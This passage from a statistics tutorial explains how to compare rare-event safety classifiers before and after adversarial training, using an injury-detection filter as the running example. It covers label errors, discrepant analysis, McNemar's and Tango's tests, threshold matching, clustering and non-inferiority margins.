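Another flaw in the test labels was the lack of an "Unsure" option, which the training labels had included and counted as injurious. A miscommunication with the labelling company removed the option from the ordinary test set, and the researchers then removed it from the adversarial test set for consistency. As a result, labellers marked many borderline attacks "Yes" (injurious). On ordinary text, the classifiers had learned to flag doubtful snippets, but the test labellers had to choose "Yes" or "No", so every doubtful snippet that they marked "No" and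 the filter flagged counted as a false alarm. Even 500 of these would add only half a percentage point to the FPR, whereas a single doubtful snippet marked "Yes" can raise a classifier's misses from two to three.

### Rechecking only the apparent errors

When a test shows 75 misses, the natural next step is to read those inputs and correct any wrong labels. Medical researchers have argued for decades about this practice, which they call discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Those who use it compare a new test with an imperfect older one, retest only the samples on which the two disagree, and correct the older result where the retest contradicts it. Green, Black and Johnson explain that the motive is reasonable, because a new test may detect infections that the older one misses, and a plain comparison would count those as false positives.

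The FDA works through an example with 220 patients, in which the new test and the older one disagree on nine. The example also gives the true state of all 220, as determined by the best available method.

| How the new test's rates are calculated | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Against the older test | 4/44 = 9.1% | 5/176 = 2.8% |
| After retesting the nine disagreements | 1/46 = 2.2% | 0/174 = 0% |
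| Against the truth for all 220 | 7/51 = 13.7% | 1/169 = 0.6% |

The new test actually misses seven patients. The older test also missed six of them, so the two tests agreed on those six and nobody retested them. Retesting only the disagreements therefore moved the FNR further from the truth. A retest can turn a disagreement into an agreement, but agreements are never retested, so the new test's score can only improve. The FDA points out that even replacing the retest with a coin flip would raise the apparent agreement.

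Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, argues on principle that the new test should play no part in deciding who has the disease. He was answering a claim that the method usually gives a less biased FPR than the plain comparison does. The FDA's numbers fit that claim, since the method's FPR of 0% is closer to the true 0.6% than the plain comparison's 2.8% is. However, the method makes the FNR more biased. It is still used, for example in *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, where researchers investigated 62 disputed results, could not resolve 34 of them, and reported that agreement on positives had improved to 95.3%.

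For a rare-event filter, it is still worth rechecking the apparent misses. In the example at the start of this section, rechecking would remove the 73 spurious misses and leave the two or three real ones. But the resulting FNR is only a lower bound, because it doesn't count injuries that both the labellers and the filter missed.

Checking one filter's misses more closely than the other's biases a comparison between them. Suppose the old and new filters are equally good, and each has 2 real misses and 73 spurious ones caused by wrong labels, 60 of which are shared. If a team reviews only the new filter's misses and corrects those labels, it will count 2 misses for the new filter and 15 for the old one, because 13 of the old filter's spurious misses were never reviewed.

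To avoid this, auditors should review both filters' apparent errors along with a random sample of examples on which the labels and the filters agree, all in shuffled order and without scores or earlier labels. The FDA says that an unbiased estimate requires checking at least some of the agreements, and *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) used such a design. Adjudicators graded every image on which the local grader and the algorithm differed, if at least one had graded the disease as moderate or worse. They also graded 75 random images that both had graded as moderate or worse, and 1,175 that neither had. For moderate or worse disease, the grade on which the grader and algorithm agreed matched the adjudicators' grade 96.3% of the time. Testers can then weight each sampled image by the number of images it represents.

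Rare errors are again hard to find by random sampling. About 73,000 of the injury filter's test snippets were labelled "harmless" and passed the baseline classifier. If ten of them were really injuries, a random sample of 1,175 would have about a 15% chance of containing even one. Comparing two classifiers can take less labelling if the sample is chosen more selectively, for example by including only the snippets on which they disagree.

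Ziegler and colleagues chose which labels to audit by whether the labellers disagreed, not by any classifier's output, so their adjudication favoured none of the four classifiers.

### Disagreement without a right answer

More careful labelling does not settle every disagreement. One of the four missed snippets ends with a character telling Logan that he didn't look so good last time. The researchers thought he was probably hurt or ill, but he could have been drunk. They commented on each missed snippet, so readers can recount the misses under stricter readings.

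| Classifier | Official labels | Without the two snippets that have another plausible reading | Only the clear-cut injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| + manual | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| + paraphrases | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| + tool-assisted | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The final classifier ties with the baseline under the official labels and is the only one with no misses under the strictest reading. The ranking therefore depends on how people read two or three ambiguous sentences. These results don't establish that the final classifier is better, because the counts are tiny and the recount itself rechecked only apparent errors.

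Evaluators can keep the readers' votes instead of forcing a single label. If three of five careful readers see an injury, the snippet can count as 0.6 of a positive, and accepting it can count as 0.6 of a miss. Evaluators can also report each rate twice, once with the ambiguous examples as positives and once as negatives. The FDA suggests this for medical tests that return an unclear result, and it works just as well for unclear labels. If a new filter looks no worse in both cases, the ambiguous examples don't affect the conclusion.

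Keeping the votes makes sense only when readers still disagree after reviewing a case again. Much disagreement is resolved on review, as the retina specialists found when they made their definitions more precise. A split vote may just mean that one reader was tired, and counting that as ambiguity would put noise back into the test. It therefore seems best to adjudicate first and keep an "unresolved" category for cases still in dispute.

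*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) has such a category, an "unknown-label set" for examples where human reviewers could not agree on a single correct label. The researchers used an algorithm to flag likely label errors in well-known test sets, and the reviewers checked the flagged examples. As in discrepant analysis, unflagged examples counted as correct without a check, so the number of errors found is a minimum.

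When they compared 34 pretrained ImageNet models on the original and corrected labels, the benchmark's conclusions were largely unchanged. This is reassuring for comparisons of overall accuracy on ImageNet, where each model makes thousands of errors, but it is weak evidence that label errors wouldn't change an FNR based on two misses.

### Language models as labellers

Language models now do much of this labelling because they are far cheaper than people. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put the cost of human rating at roughly 100 times that of Google's Gemini models for the same work. They compared the models with three human raters on 209 recordings of customer-service calls, scored from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

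Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores for clarity of speech were within one point of the human average on 91% of recordings, but this is weak evidence that the model can recognise an unclear recording. Nearly all the human scores were close to 5, so a model that always answered 5 would also have done well. A chance-corrected measure of agreement, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect, was −0.15 even among the human raters. Sayyad and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variation in the scores and not to real disagreement. The same problem arises when positives are rare, because a labeller that called every story snippet harmless would nearly always be right.

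A more informative test used eight recordings that the researchers had distorted by clipping the loud parts. Human raters lowered their audio clarity scores for all eight, while the model lowered its score for none. The equivalent check for a text labeller is to run it on known positives of many kinds, including subtle ones, and report the miss rate for each kind. This check has to be repeated for every new model. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the recordings about as well as 2.5 Flash but gave markedly lower scores than people did on several qualities. A similar shift in a text labeller would change how many inputs it marks as positive.

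The negatives also need checking, in larger numbers than the positives. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* describes a validation budget sized mainly for negatives, because the model's false positive rate does the most damage and is hard to measure when it is small. It also warns that a model's error rates on a convenient validation sample can differ from those on the content that matters most, for example if high-risk posts are harder to label.

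Shared mistakes are a bigger worry when the labeller is a model than when it is a person. If the filter is itself a language model, a labeller trained on similar text may miss the same injuries, and the test would not count those misses. Ziegler and colleagues met a related problem when they tried to have a language model write attacks on their filter. They reasoned that they could not rely on the model being more accurate than their best classifier, because if it were, they could extract its knowledge and use that as the new classifier. The argument is weaker for test labels, since a developer can run a large, slow model on 100,000 test inputs but perhaps not on all live traffic. It is still a reason to have people label the inputs in which both the large model and the filter find nothing wrong, or at least a random sample of them.

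## Comparing two classifiers on the same examples

Once the labels are final, the developer runs both the old and new classifiers on every example in the held-out set, so neither gets an easier test by luck. A gap between their error rates may still not be caused by adversarial training. The two thresholds may not be comparable, or there may be too few errors to tell a real change from chance.

### Matching the thresholds

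Two classifiers with the same threshold can flag different numbers of inputs. In the injury-filter experiment, the baseline and the classifier trained with paraphrases both had a threshold of 0.174%, but the baseline flagged 25.5% of harmless snippets and the other classifier flagged 27.8%.

The baseline and the paraphrase-trained classifier missed the same two injuries, but the paraphrase-trained one raised about 2,200 more false alarms. If its threshold had been raised to match the baseline's FPR, it would still have missed those two injuries and perhaps others. The final classifier flagged only 24.5% of harmless snippets, so matching the baseline's FPR would mean lowering its threshold, which could reduce its misses but not increase them.

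A fairer comparison fixes one rate and compares the other:

1. Run both classifiers on a tuning set that is separate from the test set.
2. For each classifier, find the threshold at which it flags a chosen share of the tuning negatives, such as 1%.
3. Freeze both thresholds, run the classifiers on the test set and compare their FNRs.

Holding the FPR fixed is usually better than holding the FNR fixed, because negatives are plentiful. With 2,000 positives in the tuning set, a threshold meant to give an FNR of 0.1% would depend on the two lowest-scoring ones.

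Tuning both classifiers to the same target FPR only approximately matches their true FPRs. With $m$ tuning negatives and a target FPR of $r$, the true FPR at the chosen threshold typically differs from $r$ by about $\sqrt{r(1-r)/m}$. For a 1% target and 1,000 negatives, this error is about 0.3 percentage points, so one classifier could easily have a true FPR of 0.7% and the other 1.3%.

This problem appears in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), which tests detectors of AI-written text. Saha and colleagues set the threshold of each open-source detector so that it flagged none of the human-written reviews in a calibration set. On other human-written reviews, a detector called Fast-DetectGPT flagged 0.2%, and a variant that also used the text of the paper under review flagged 0.9%. On a harder set of reviews,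 the variant caught 75.3% of those that AI had written from a basic prompt, compared with 72.1% for the original. But the variant also flagged 9.5% of human reviews that AI had only polished, compared with 4.6% for the original, and Saha and colleagues count those as false positives. Some of the three-point gain, possibly all of it, may come from the variant flagging more reviews of every kind, even though both detectors had an FPR of 0% on the calibration set.

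A developer can include the threshold error in the final result by using the bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data:

1. Draw a new tuning set from the real one, at random and with replacement, and choose both thresholds again.
2. Draw a new test set in the same way, keeping each example's two scores together.
3. Calculate the difference between the two FNRs.
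4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Choosing the thresholds again each time makes sense for testing which classifier better separates positives from negatives. If the developer has already chosen two thresholds and only wants to know how those two filters perform, they should keep the thresholds fixed and report the test-set FPRs alongside the FNRs.

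Comparing ROC curves avoids having to choose a single threshold. Comparing them over a narrow range of acceptable FPRs, chosen before the test, is more useful than comparing the total area under each curve, which includes FPRs that no developer would accept. If a filter must stay below a 1% FPR, only the first 1% of the curve's width matters. If the true positive rate fell by ten percentage points throughout that range, the total area would fall by only 0.001.

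### How uncertain is a single rate?

Ziegler and colleagues give 95% intervals for their false positive rates but not for their false negative rates. The baseline missed 2 of 2,447 injuries, or 0.08%. The textbook 95% interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.03% to 0.19%, but an error rate can't be negative. The method fails here because it assumes a symmetrical bell curve, which is a poor fit when there are only two errors.

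The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which two or more misses would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which two or fewer would be that unlikely:

$$\Pr(X \geq 2 \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad \Pr(X \leq 2 \mid p_U) = 0.025.$$

For 2 misses in 2,447 injuries, the interval for the true miss rate is about 0.01% to 0.3%. A filter that misses an average of seven in 2,447 could still have produced this result.

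The Wilson interval is a common alternative that needs no special software. With $\hat{p}$ for the observed rate, $n$ for the number of positives and $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Here it runs from 0.02% to 0.30%, so the two intervals have nearly the same upper end. Clopper–Pearson covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, while Wilson's coverage is close to 95% on average but sometimes falls below it. Clopper–Pearson is therefore the cautious choice for a safety filter.

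The bootstrap works badly with so few errors. About one resample in seven contains neither of the missed snippets, so the interval starts at zero, and its upper end is five misses, or 0.20%. If the test had no misses, every resample would also have none, and the interval would be 0% to 0%.

Checking whether two classifiers' intervals overlap ignores which examples each one got wrong. Suppose an old filter misses 40 of the 2,447 injuries, and a new one misses the same 40 plus ten more. The intervals for their miss rates are about 1.2% to 2.2% and 1.5% to 2.7%, which overlap a lot. But the new filter did worse on ten injuries and better on none, which would be very unlikely if the two were equally good.

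### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs, which are the examples that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. If the two classifiers have the same true error rate, each is equally likely to be the correct one in any discordant pair.

Take the positives. Let $n_{\text{old}}$ be the number that only the old filter missed, $n_{\text{new}}$ the number that only the new filter missed, $D$ their sum and $k$ the smaller of the two. The exact two-sided p-value is the chance that $D$ fair tosses would split at least this unevenly:

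$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{D}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{D}\right).$$

For the ten new misses above, $D = 10$ and $k = 0$, so $p = 2/1{,}024$, or 0.2%.

The developer should run the test separately on the positives and the negatives. *Compbdt*, which describes a program for comparing medical tests, gives this as the traditional approach when both are used on the same patients. Running the test once on all the examples would compare overall accuracy, and at a base rate of 2.4% the result would depend mostly on the negatives.

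Published error rates are not enough to run McNemar's test. *Conditional Relative Odds Ratio and Comparison of Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* points out that a paired table contains the ordinary totals, but nobody can work backwards from the totals to the paired table. Testers therefore need to keep each classifier's decision on each example. For the injury filter, Ziegler and colleagues published every missed snippet with the classifiers that missed it, so readers can build the table for the positives:

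| | Final classifier caught it | Final classifier missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline caught it** | 2,444 | 1 |
| **Baseline missed it** | 1 | 1 |

Both classifiers missed the mention of an old teacher. Only the baseline missed the line about Alex, who died, and only the final classifier missed the remark that Logan hadn't looked so good. With one discordant pair in each direction, the formula gives 1.5, which the cap reduces to $p = 1$.

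A p-value of 1 does not show that the two classifiers are equally good, because with so few misses the test could hardly have given a significant result. Significance at the usual 5% level requires at least six discordant pairs. Five pairs all in one direction give $p = 2/32$, or 6.3%, and six give $p = 2/64$, or 3.1%. The next table applies this to the case where the old filter has only two misses.

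| Old misses that the new filter catches | New misses needed for significance | Total misses for the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |

If the final classifier had still missed both injuries that the baseline missed, its misses would have had to rise from 2 to 8 before the test detected a difference. A tripling from 2 to 6 would have counted as "no significant difference".

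Testing several classifiers requires even stronger evidence, because each extra test adds another chance of a false result. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues combine exact McNemar tests with the Holm–Bonferroni correction in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026). The correction compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. For the FNRs of the three adversarially trained injury filters, the smallest p-value must be at most 1.7%. That takes seven discordant pairs in one direction, or a rise from 2 misses to 9.

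The exact test is somewhat too cautious, since a few discordant pairs can produce only a few distinct p-values and the cut-off usually falls between two of them. A variant called the mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed split, so five discordant pairs in one direction are enough for a significant result ($p$ = 3.1%). Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend it over the exact version. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses it whenever two classifiers have fewer than 20 discordant pairs, because the common chi-squared approximation is inaccurate with so few.

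The exact, mid-p and chi-squared versions of the test usually give similar results. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated comparisons in which a test should have detected a real difference about 80% of the time. The median detection rate was 76% for the exact version and 79% for both mid-p and the chi-squared approximation. The choice can still decide a close case. On a benchmark of 10,042 questions, two language models differed by 0.46 percentage points, and the p-value was 4.9% with the approximation and 5.4% with the exact test, on either side of the usual 5% threshold. A developer should therefore choose the version before seeing the results. The argument for using mid-p to check for harm from adversarial training is that missing a regression is probably worse than raising a false alarm.

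### The same test on the false positives

The injury filter's test set had 97,586 negatives, and here the problem of small numbers disappears. With thousands of discordant pairs, the chi-squared approximation is accurate, and its square root gives the gap in standard errors:

$$z = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{old}}}},$$

where $n_{\text{new}}$ and $n_{\text{old}}$ now count the harmless snippets that only one of the two classifiers flagged.

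The paper doesn't give these two counts, but the published rates put a lower bound on $z$. The paraphrase-trained classifier's FPR was 2.3 points above the baseline's, so the numerator is about 2,240. The denominator would be largest if the two classifiers flagged harmless snippets independently, which would give about 38,200 discordant pairs and a $z$ of about 11.5. Ziegler and colleagues say that most false positives were common to all four classifiers, so there were fewer discordant pairs and $z$ is higher. Chance in the choice of test snippets can't explain a gap of more than 11 standard errors. The final classifier's one-point fall is also at least about five standard errors from zero.

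The experiment could therefore detect small changes in the FPR but could barely detect changes in the FNR. The FNR mattered more, because the filter was built to prevent false negatives, whereas the story generator could simply try again after a false positive. The same will be true of tests on most filters for rare events, so a table of p-values can easily give the impression that only the FPR changed.

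The developer also can't judge from statistical significance alone whether the difference matters. In a message filter, a false positive rate 2.3 percentage points higher would block 23 more of every 1,000 harmless messages.

### Examples that share a source

McNemar's test treats the discordant pairs as independent. If six new misses all come from one conversation about a single subject, they may be one failure counted six times, and the p-value of 3.1% would then be far too low.

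One simple remedy is to count each conversation once. For each conversation, the developer notes whether the new filter made more mistakes than the old one, fewer, or the same number, and then applies the exact test to the conversations where the numbers differ. The six misses now count as one result. With a larger test set, the developer can use the bootstrap and resample whole conversations instead of single messages.

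The design effect measures how much information clustering removes:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (\bar{m} - 1)\,\rho.$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average number of examples per cluster. The correlation $\rho$ measures how alike the examples in a cluster are, from 0 when they are no more alike than any others to 1 when they are identical. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the number of independent examples that would be equally informative. For instance, if $\rho = 0.3$, 2,400 harmful messages, ten from each of 240 users, have a design effect of 3.7 and are about as informative as 650 independent messages.

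For a comparison, $\rho$ should describe the difference between the two classifiers' errors on each message, not either classifier's errors alone. If both classifiers get every message in a conversation wrong, the difference is zero on every message, and the conversation adds no discordant pairs.

Even a tiny correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 percentage points apart, and $\rho$ was only 0.036. But with about 859 questions per subject, the design effect was 31.5. A reliable comparison of these two models would therefore need about 13,600 questions, more than the test contains, instead of the 432 needed if the questions were independent.

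The result depends on what counts as a cluster. The test was too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs without any correction, six with subjects as clusters, five with each subject split in half, and all nine with four bands of difficulty. The right choice of clusters depends on how the results will be used. Subjects are the right clusters if the aim is to predict performance on new subjects, but the correction is too severe if every future test will cover the same 14 subjects. Users are the right clusters for a filter that will keep getting new users. Difficulty bands are harder to justify, since Kotawala defined them by how well the same ten models did on each question.

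Clustering by story should barely affect the injury filter. If the archive holds about six million stories, as estimated earlier, random sampling would produce only about 830 pairs of test snippets from the same story, so fewer than 2% of snippets would share a story with another snippet.

### Two trained models or two training methods

McNemar's test compares two particular classifiers, which is what a developer needs when deciding whether to replace one filter with another. A researcher who asks whether adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy, however, is comparing two training methods, and each method could have produced many different classifiers, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

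Two classifiers with the same accuracy can disagree on many examples. *Positive-Congruent Training* compares two image networks that differ only in their starting weights. Both reach 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, but they disagree on 10.4% of the images.

Changing the random seed can also change the error rate. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, fine-tuned BERT-base on several language tasks, then repeated the fine-tuning with different random seeds. On RTE, a small task with about 2,500 training examples, accuracy was 67.2% for the old version and 63.2% for the new one. If the new version had also been trained on adversarial examples, a reader might naturally have blamed them for the four-point loss.

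To compare methods, researchers need several runs of each. With $k$ runs per method, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{k} + \sigma_{\text{test}}^2},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs of the same method and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ is the uncertainty from the choice of test examples. For the injury filter's FPR, $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ is at most 0.2 percentage points. Suppose that $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is one point, which is a guess because the paper doesn't report it. With one run per method, the standard error is 1.4 points, and the paraphrase-trained classifier's 2.3-point rise is only 1.6 standard errors, which could well be chance. With five runs per method, the standard error would be 0.66 points and the same rise would be convincing. Adding more test snippets to the single-run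 comparison would achieve almost nothing.

The 2.3-point difference can therefore be overwhelming evidence that one classifier flags more examples than another, but weak evidence that training on paraphrases caused the difference.

Redwood's researchers had already trained 25 models for each of the four classifiers, using various seeds and learning rates, and they had the test labels. Once they had settled on the final four models, they could have run all 100 on the test set to measure how much the FPR varies when only the seed changes.

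If a developer always trains 25 models and keeps the best, that search is part of the method, so repeating the method means training a new set of 25. Comparing the average run of each method is better for understanding what adversarial training does to a classifier. To predict the quality of the filter that users will get, it's better to repeat the search, or to approximate this by picking the best from random subsets of the existing runs.

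### New errors behind an unchanged total

The injury filter's baseline and final classifier each missed two injuries, but not the same two. The total number of errors can stay the same even when the new classifier makes many errors that the old one didn't. Xie and colleagues measured how common these new errors, called negative flips, are when developers update text classifiers. They replaced BERT-base with either the same model trained from a new seed or the larger BERT-large. One of the tasks, QQP, was to decide whether two questions have the same meaning.

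| Task | New seed: change in accuracy (points) | New seed: negative flips | Larger model: change in accuracy (points) | Larger model: negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | +0.96 | 3.36% | +2.59 | 3.16% |
| MRPC | 0.00 | 4.17% | +1.72 | 5.88% |
| QQP | −0.20 | 2.32% | +0.35 | 2.82% |
| MNLI | −0.27 | 3.56% | +2.28 | 3.95% |

On QQP, the larger model's negative flip rate was eight times its gain in accuracy, but a new seed alone, with no change to the method, caused negative flips on 2.32% of inputs. On CoLA, the new seed caused more negative flips than the larger model did. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that small changes such as a new seed were also enough to cause negative flips on tasks where the output is a structure, such as a parse of a sentence, instead of a single class. No update it studied had a negative flip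 rate below 1.55%.

A count of negative flips after adversarial training therefore needs a baseline. The developer can retrain the old classifier on the old data with a new seed and count the negative flips between the two copies. Only an increase over that number is evidence that the adversarial examples had an effect.

*Positive-Congruent Training* also offers a way to compare flip rates between classifiers with different accuracy. It divides the negative flip rate by the rate that would occur if the two models' errors were unrelated:

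$$\text{relative NFR} = \frac{\text{NFR}}{(1 - E_{\text{old}})\,E_{\text{new}}},$$

where $E_{\text{old}}$ and $E_{\text{new}}$ are the overall error rates. The two copies with 78.3% accuracy have an error rate of 21.7%. If half of their disagreements are negative flips, the NFR is 5.2%. Unrelated errors would give 17.0%, so the relative rate is 31%.

For a rare-event filter, it is better to count flips separately among positives and negatives, as with the error rates. The injury filter had one negative flip (Logan) and one positive flip (Alex) among the positives. Among the negatives, the final classifier had a lower FPR than the baseline but still raised some new false alarms. Ziegler and colleagues give an example of one that no other classifier raised, in which the crew of a stricken spaceship put on pressure suits and wait by an airlock for their attackers.

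Two versions of a filter can make the same number of errors on different inputs. This matters to a user whose harmless message went through yesterday but is blocked today, and it may matter to other software that depends on the old decisions. But for a filter meant to prevent rare disasters, a missed threat is equally dangerous whether or not the previous version would have caught it. The best reason for the developer to read the examples whose decisions changed is that they show what kind of input has become harder. If ten new misses all involve sarcasm, they suggest a specific fault, even if ten unrelated old misses have disappeared.

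Overall accuracy can rise while many correct answers become wrong. Vaccarino and colleagues studied language models that translate word problems into formal specifications for a solver. Asking a model to review and repair its own specifications raised average accuracy by about four percentage points but broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct.

Developers can train a classifier to have fewer negative flips. Focal distillation, the method in *Positive-Congruent Training*, penalizes the new model when its output on a training example differs from the old model's, with extra weight on examples that the old model got right. For a network trained twice on ImageNet, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging many networks reduced the negative flip rate further, to 1.7%, but needed about 16 times as many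 parameters. The averaged networks never used the old model's answers, which suggests that many negative flips come from random variation between training runs.

Robustness can regress in the same way. Angioni and colleagues define a robustness negative flip as an input on which every attack fails against the old model but some attack succeeds against the new one. They found these flips in leading image classifiers even where the newer model was more robust on average. To measure them, testers have to run a new attack against each model, because an attack designed for the old one may miss the new one's weaknesses. Angioni and colleagues propose combining adversarial training with a penalty for moving away from the old model on attacked images that it classified correctly. In their experiments, this reduced both kinds of negative flip and still improved accuracy and robustness.

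## Showing that error rates have not risen: margins and sample sizes

To support a claim that adversarial training did no harm, the developer has to decide how large a rise in error rates would matter and then show that the data rule out a rise that large. A non-significant result from McNemar's test is not enough, because the sample may have been too small to detect such a rise.

### Why a non-significant result proves little

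*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) gives a medical example of mistaking a non-significant result for evidence of no difference. A trial compared two treatments for internal bleeding in 100 patients, although a sample-size calculation had called for 1,800. With so few patients, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by the amount the researchers considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

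The injury-filter test was also unlikely to detect a large rise in false negatives. If the final classifier's true false negative rate (FNR) had been double the baseline's, and it had caught half of the injuries that the baseline missed, the exact McNemar test with 2,447 positives would have had less than a 4% chance of detecting the change.

Results that are inconclusive individually can be clear when combined. Altman and Bland mention 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack. Only five were statistically significant, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. A developer with several small test sets should therefore pool them before deciding that error rates have not changed.

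Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. The alternatives Halsey recommends to biologists include confidence intervals and equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter.

### The non-inferiority test

A developer checking for harm needs only half of an equivalence test, because a fall in the error rate is welcome. This one-sided version is called a non-inferiority test:

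1. Before seeing any results, choose a margin, which is the largest rise in the error rate that would be acceptable.
2. Run both filters on the same examples and compute a 95% interval for the change in the error rate.
3. Compare the interval with the margin.

The new filter passes if the whole interval lies below the margin and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the margin falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive, and the developer must either collect more data or decide without a clear answer.

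A filter can pass the test even if its error rate is statistically significantly higher than the old filter's. For example, if the margin is one percentage point and the confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.2 to 0.6 points, the error rate has risen, but by an amount the developer has already declared acceptable. If the test is small, the result can be inconclusive even when the new filter makes fewer errors than the old one.

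With a 95% interval, a filter whose true rise equals the margin has about a 2.5% chance of passing. Some researchers use a 90% interval, which raises that chance to 5%. *Small incision lenticule extraction (SMILE) versus laser in-situ keratomileusis (LASIK)*, the protocol for a trial of two kinds of eye surgery, uses a 90% interval with a margin of 5% fixed in advance.

When a study measures several outcomes, each is judged separately. *Comparing the Ratio of Therapist Support to Internet Sessions* tested whether veterans did as well with less support from a therapist. Immediately after treatment, four of the five outcomes passed and the fifth was inconclusive. Three months later, the fifth passed but one of the other four was inconclusive.

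Ziegler and colleagues required the lower end of the win rate's interval for story quality to stay above 48%, which was in effect a non-inferiority test with a margin of two percentage points. All four classifiers passed in the final quality check, with lower ends between 48.5% and 48.9%. Ziegler and colleagues set no such margin for the error rates.

### Tango's interval for the change in an error rate

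The usual confidence interval for a paired difference is unreliable when errors are rare. If two filters miss exactly the same injuries, the interval has zero width, as if the test had proved their error rates identical. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, derived an interval that still works in this case.

The idea is to try out every possible value of the true change, $\theta$, and keep those that fit the data. Of $n$ positives, let $n_{\text{new}}$ be the number that only the new filter missed and $n_{\text{old}}$ the number that only the old filter missed. For each $\theta$, the method calculates how many standard errors separate the observed change from the assumed one:

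$$Z(\theta) = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}} - n\theta}{\sqrt{n\left(2\hat{q}_\theta + \theta(1-\theta)\right)}}.$$

Here $\hat{q}_\theta$ is the best estimate of how often only the old filter misses, assuming that the true change is $\theta$. It is

$$\hat{q}_\theta = \frac{\sqrt{B^2 - 8nC} - B}{4n},$$

with $B = (2n - n_{\text{new}} + n_{\text{old}})\theta - n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{old}}$ and $C = -n_{\text{old}}\,\theta(1-\theta)$. The 95% interval contains every $\theta$ for which $Z(\theta)$ is between −1.96 and 1.96. If $\theta$ is zero, the formula reduces to McNemar's test.

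The injury filter's baseline and final classifier each missed one positive that the other caught, so the observed change in FNR is zero. If the true rise were 0.193 percentage points, the final classifier would miss, on average, 4.73 more of the 2,447 positives than the baseline. The standard error at that value is 2.41 misses, so the observed change is 1.96 standard errors below it, which makes 0.193 points the upper limit of the 95% interval. By symmetry, the interval runs from −0.19 to +0.19 points. The baseline's FNR was 0.08%, so the test doesn't rule out a rise to 0.27%, more than three times as high.

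The textbook interval for the same data would be ±0.11 points, which is too narrow. In simulations with 30 to 80 pairs, Tango found that older tests with a nominal 5% error rate could wrongly declare equivalence almost 19% of the time. The new test's error rate stayed between 3.6% and 5.3%. But those simulations used response rates of 50% and 80%, and the injury filter's misses are far rarer. A more cautious bound for the filter, which ignores the repaired miss and applies the Clopper–Pearson method to the single new one, allows a rise of up to 0.23 points.

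The next table applies the test to all three adversarially trained classifiers. The margins are a doubling of the baseline's FNR (a rise of 0.08 points) and a rise of one point in the false positive rate (FPR). These margins are illustrative, since nobody set them before the experiment. The FPR intervals treat each classifier's errors as independent of the baseline's, because the numbers of discordant pairs are not published. Paired intervals would probably be narrower and lead to the same conclusions.

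| Compared with the baseline | Change in FNR (points) | Verdict | Change in FPR (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + manual | −0.12 to +0.23 | Inconclusive | +1.1 to +1.9 | Fail |
| + paraphrases | −0.16 to +0.16 | Inconclusive | +1.9 to +2.7 | Fail |
| + tool-assisted | −0.19 to +0.19 | Inconclusive | −1.4 to −0.6 | Pass |

The classifier trained with paraphrases missed the same two injuries as the baseline, but its FNR verdict is still inconclusive. When there are no discordant pairs, the upper end of Tango's interval is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, where $z = 1.96$. Getting this below 0.08 percentage points takes about 4,700 positives, nearly twice as many as the test set had. This test set could have ruled out a doubling only if the new classifier had made fewer misses than the baseline.

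### How many examples are enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For a paired comparison at the 5% significance level, the number of examples required is approximately

$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2},$$

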